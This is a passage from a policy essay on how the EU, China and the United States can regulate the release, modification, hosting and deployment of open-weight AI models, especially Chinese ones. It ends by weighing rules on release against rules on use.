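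The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data takes more computation on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small ones. It acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify. The test is a reasonable measure of new capabilities, since someone who uses that much computation has probably made a substantially different model. But changing a model's values takes very little computation, so the test is a poor measure of those changes.

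The threshold may not be decisive, because the guidelines call it only an "indicative criterion" for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Someone who removes the safety refusals from a very powerful model might change its systemic risk with a few hours of training, and the European Commission could argue that this makes them a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* weakens that argument by presenting the one-third threshold as the test itself. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

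If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation went into training the original model, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other. Modifiers who exceed the threshold have to document only their own changes and new data, unless the original model posed a systemic risk, in which case they take on the full set of safety duties.

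The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, appears not to have changed the rules for modifiers. The summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists new deadlines and a new prohibition, but no such change.

Other European laws can reach a modifier who stays below the threshold. From 9 December 2026, a revised directive on product liability treats software as a product and anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. A company that removed a model's refusals on self-harm and sold the result could be liable if a user came to harm. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not offensive or one-sided opinions. It also exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity.

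### Deployers, repositories and users in Europe

The firm in Munich has its own duties because the AI Act regulates finished products separately from the models inside them. It must design its chatbot to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. It must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect, and a deployer that publishes such text to inform the public must usually disclose that AI generated it. These duties apply even if the model has an open licence. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), in Chinese, notes that about 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, but no leading Chinese model developer has signed it. European companies that build on Chinese models therefore have to do more of the compliance work themselves.

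If an employer turned the chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties on data and bias that apply from December 2027. National authorities will have to enforce many of these rules, and they are behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their main point of contact (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, also in Chinese).

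Hugging Face, like other hosting services, has to respond when someone notifies it of illegal content. But nearly every capable model can produce Holocaust denial, and a file with that ability is not a denial. A hosting service would have better reason to remove a model whose description advertises it for that purpose. People who run a model privately have no duties as deployers under the AI Act, though criminal law still applies to whatever they publish.

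### China's rules at home and abroad

Article 2 of China's Interim Measures limits the content rules to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a firm in Munich can serve Germans without passing China's content tests. It is also unclear whether publishing weights counts as such a service. The restrictions still affect Chinese models used in Munich because most Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China, and the national standard tests a model's answers before any filter changes them.

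If a company in Shanghai offered the university's version to the Chinese public, that company would have to file with the regulator and meet the content rules, no matter who modified the model. The regulator can order technical measures, such as blocking, against a foreign service that breaks the rules.

China's government could stop its companies from releasing weights if it wanted to. Webster considers why it hasn't. He thinks it is unlikely to ban releases over the common prediction that open models will eventually help dissidents. The best models need hardware costing up to millions of dollars, their weights already contain some political restrictions, and anyone who used one to organise people would still have to reach them through platforms that check identities and monitor users. His argument is persuasive for large movements, but a curious person could still use a small model on a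 laptop to learn about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

Webster expects cyberattacks or biological weapons to worry officials more. Leading Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, so Beijing may also believe it can watch what goes wrong in the United States and still have time to act. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026) in the *South China Morning Post*, thinks China may decide that models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos are too dangerous to release openly. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts that Beijing will treat different models differently. In July 2026, however, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, one of China's strongest models.

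Export controls could still limit future releases. China's commerce ministry reportedly held talks with large developers in July, which the research firm Trivium China said could reshape how Chinese companies publish weights. Draft controls followed in October.

If the final terms exempted technology that is already public, R1 and every other model that people can now download should stay available. The availability of new models would be less certain, because a model is not public until its developer uploads it, and officials could refuse even a simplified licence. If the controls covered installing a model abroad but not using it over the internet, they would also favour hosted access. A Chinese company could then sell a restricted model's answers to Germans from servers in China but might need permission to install the same model in Munich. Foreign customers using the hosted model would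 be subject to the company's service-side filters, and could not remove them or the refusals in the weights.

### What an American ban could reach

The United States has no general rule against downloading or running a Chinese model. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List in 2025, and that officials have since looked at procurement limits, regulatory pressure and security warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has raised the possibility of sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE. Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October 2026 the government had neither added the laboratories to the list nor imposed sanctions.

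Supporters of restrictions accuse Chinese developers of building their models by distilling American ones without permission. They can also point to slanted answers and insecure code that researchers have found in some Chinese models. Opponents reply that a ban would mostly hurt Americans. Writers for the legal publication Lawfare point out that the models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have helped defend against cyberattacks.

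In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies signed a letter opposing early restrictions on open models. More than 230 organisations eventually joined them, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. Anthropic was not among the early signatories, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that it wants a ban. He supports compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

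A ban would also raise legal problems that a ban on imported hardware does not. The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company, but someone who downloads a file from an American repository sends the Chinese developer nothing. Sanctions could forbid dealings with the developer, but the main sanctions law does not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Congress could write a new law, but it would have to comply with the First Amendment.

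In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects the source code of encryption software because programmers use it to communicate. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read billions of numbers and understand them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers their legal status unclear but still wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

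If a ban survived in court, American cloud companies, repositories and large businesses would probably obey it. People with private copies could ignore it, and foreign websites would keep offering the files. The government would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. R1 1776 is an American company's version of a Chinese model, SEA-LION is partly a Singaporean government project built on Alibaba's weights, and CTGT trained an OpenAI model on DeepSeek's answers about finance. If the ban covered only the original models, people could easily evade it by using derivatives. Extending it to every derivative would restrict allies' models too, and enforcement would depend on records that many modifiers don't keep.

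The table sets out what the three jurisdictions can demand, including possible measures that they have not adopted.

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Copyright policy and training summary; more if the model is not truly open or poses a systemic risk | Filing and content rules if it serves the mainland public; perhaps an export licence | No federal duty to make a model's politics neutral, except as a condition of government contracts; sanctions are possible |
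| Repository | Action on notices of illegal content | Removal of banned content; officials can block foreign sites | Removal of models, if Congress or the administration bans them |
| Modifier | Provider duties, usually only above the one-third threshold; product liability for some harms | Filing and content rules only if it serves the mainland public | Consumer law if it deceives customers |
| Deployer | AI notices, and bias duties for high-risk uses from December 2027 | Filing, content rules and repeated tests | Discrimination and consumer law |
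| User | National speech law | Broad limits on online speech | Few limits on speech |

### Licences, app bans and other levers

Developers can try to avoid a country's rules by excluding it from the licence. Tencent has released Hunyuan models under licences that do not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea, and Meta's Llama 4 licence withholds rights from people and companies based in the EU. The Commission's guidelines accept a clear exclusion but pass the developer's duties to whoever builds the model into a product for the European market. If the firm in Munich used such a model, it would breach the licence and have to summarise training data it had never seen. The exclusion may deter careful companies, but it does not stop anonymous users from running the model.

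A licence is even less useful for preserving national values. Under the guidelines, an open licence can prohibit uses that seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and treat users fairly. It must still let people modify the model freely. A ministry that required people who modify the model to keep its refusals, or banned them from criticising the government, would lose the exemption.

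Repositories and commercial hosts are easier to regulate than individual users. Few people can afford to run the largest models themselves, so a rule for the cloud companies that host these models would affect most of the people who use them. Alibaba and Moonshot already want revenue from such hosts, which gives them a reason to identify the hosts. Such a rule would become less effective as models shrink, because people can run a model that fits on a phone without a cloud company.

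App bans affect only the developer's own service. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months from February. Both acted over privacy, and a ban makes sense for that purpose because a person who runs R1 at home sends DeepSeek nothing. But a ban makes little sense as a remedy for political slant, because the weights remained available. An Italian who switched to another company's copy avoided DeepSeek's filters but still got the refusals trained into the model.

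Procurement rules are more precise than app bans because they let a government set conditions for each use of a model, such as disclosure of the starting model and a passing score in the government's own audit. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's app from state government devices in early 2025, but those bans don't address a modified copy of the model on a secure server. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies are already evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. Procurement rules bind only the government and its suppliers, but they cover the national chatbots that citizens are most likely to take as official.

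Duties on deployers also cover private services and can follow local law exactly. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that many legal frameworks do not yet distinguish open-weight models from proprietary ones, so a company cannot assume that downloading a model reduces its responsibilities. But deployers control only part of what they are responsible for. The firm in Munich can add a filter and test its chatbot, but it cannot inspect the Hangzhou company's pretraining documents.

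### Regulating release or regulating use

The argument for regulating release starts from the fact that nobody can undo it. Before release, one company has the weights and knows how it trained them. Afterwards, thousands of people may have copies, and the most dangerous people among them will ignore any duties the law places on deployers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes that developers earn the right to release a model more openly by assessing its risks and demonstrating that it is safe. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes bans but argues that developers of open models, like other developers, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

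Those who would regulate how models are used, rather than their release, argue that the same weights can translate a hospital leaflet or write a fraudulent email, and that only the email harms anyone. The Atlantic Council summarizes this position as "Regulate conduct, not code". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that the firms that provide access to a model are often best placed to act. Controls on release also burden people who do nothing wrong. Just Security warns that export controls would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, while doing little about domestic misuse.

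Rules on release suit dangerous capabilities better than national values, because they matter most when the authorities can't act in time after something goes wrong or can't find anyone to act against. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, a fine for the deployer would come too late, and there might be no deployer. A chatbot that denies the Holocaust also does damage, but a court can identify the company that runs it and order a correction.

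Values, unlike pathogens, also vary by country, so a content test before release would either impose one country's rules on everyone or require a separate model for each country. Such a test would let officials decide, before anyone can download a model, which opinions it may express. A release rule on content is easier to defend when countries agree about the harm. From 2 December 2026, for example, the EU bans AI systems whose providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent them from producing child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

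Regulating use leaves deployers responsible for slants that others put in the model, possibly without telling them. Requiring disclosure would help without restricting what anyone may publish. Developers could report which political questions their models refuse in each language, and modifiers could list the examples they added, however little computation they used. The EU exempts most open models from its closest existing documentation requirements, and it requires nothing from modifiers below the computation threshold. If the firm in Munich had had a list of the examples added in Lyon, it could have searched them for Holocaust denial before putting the chatbot online.
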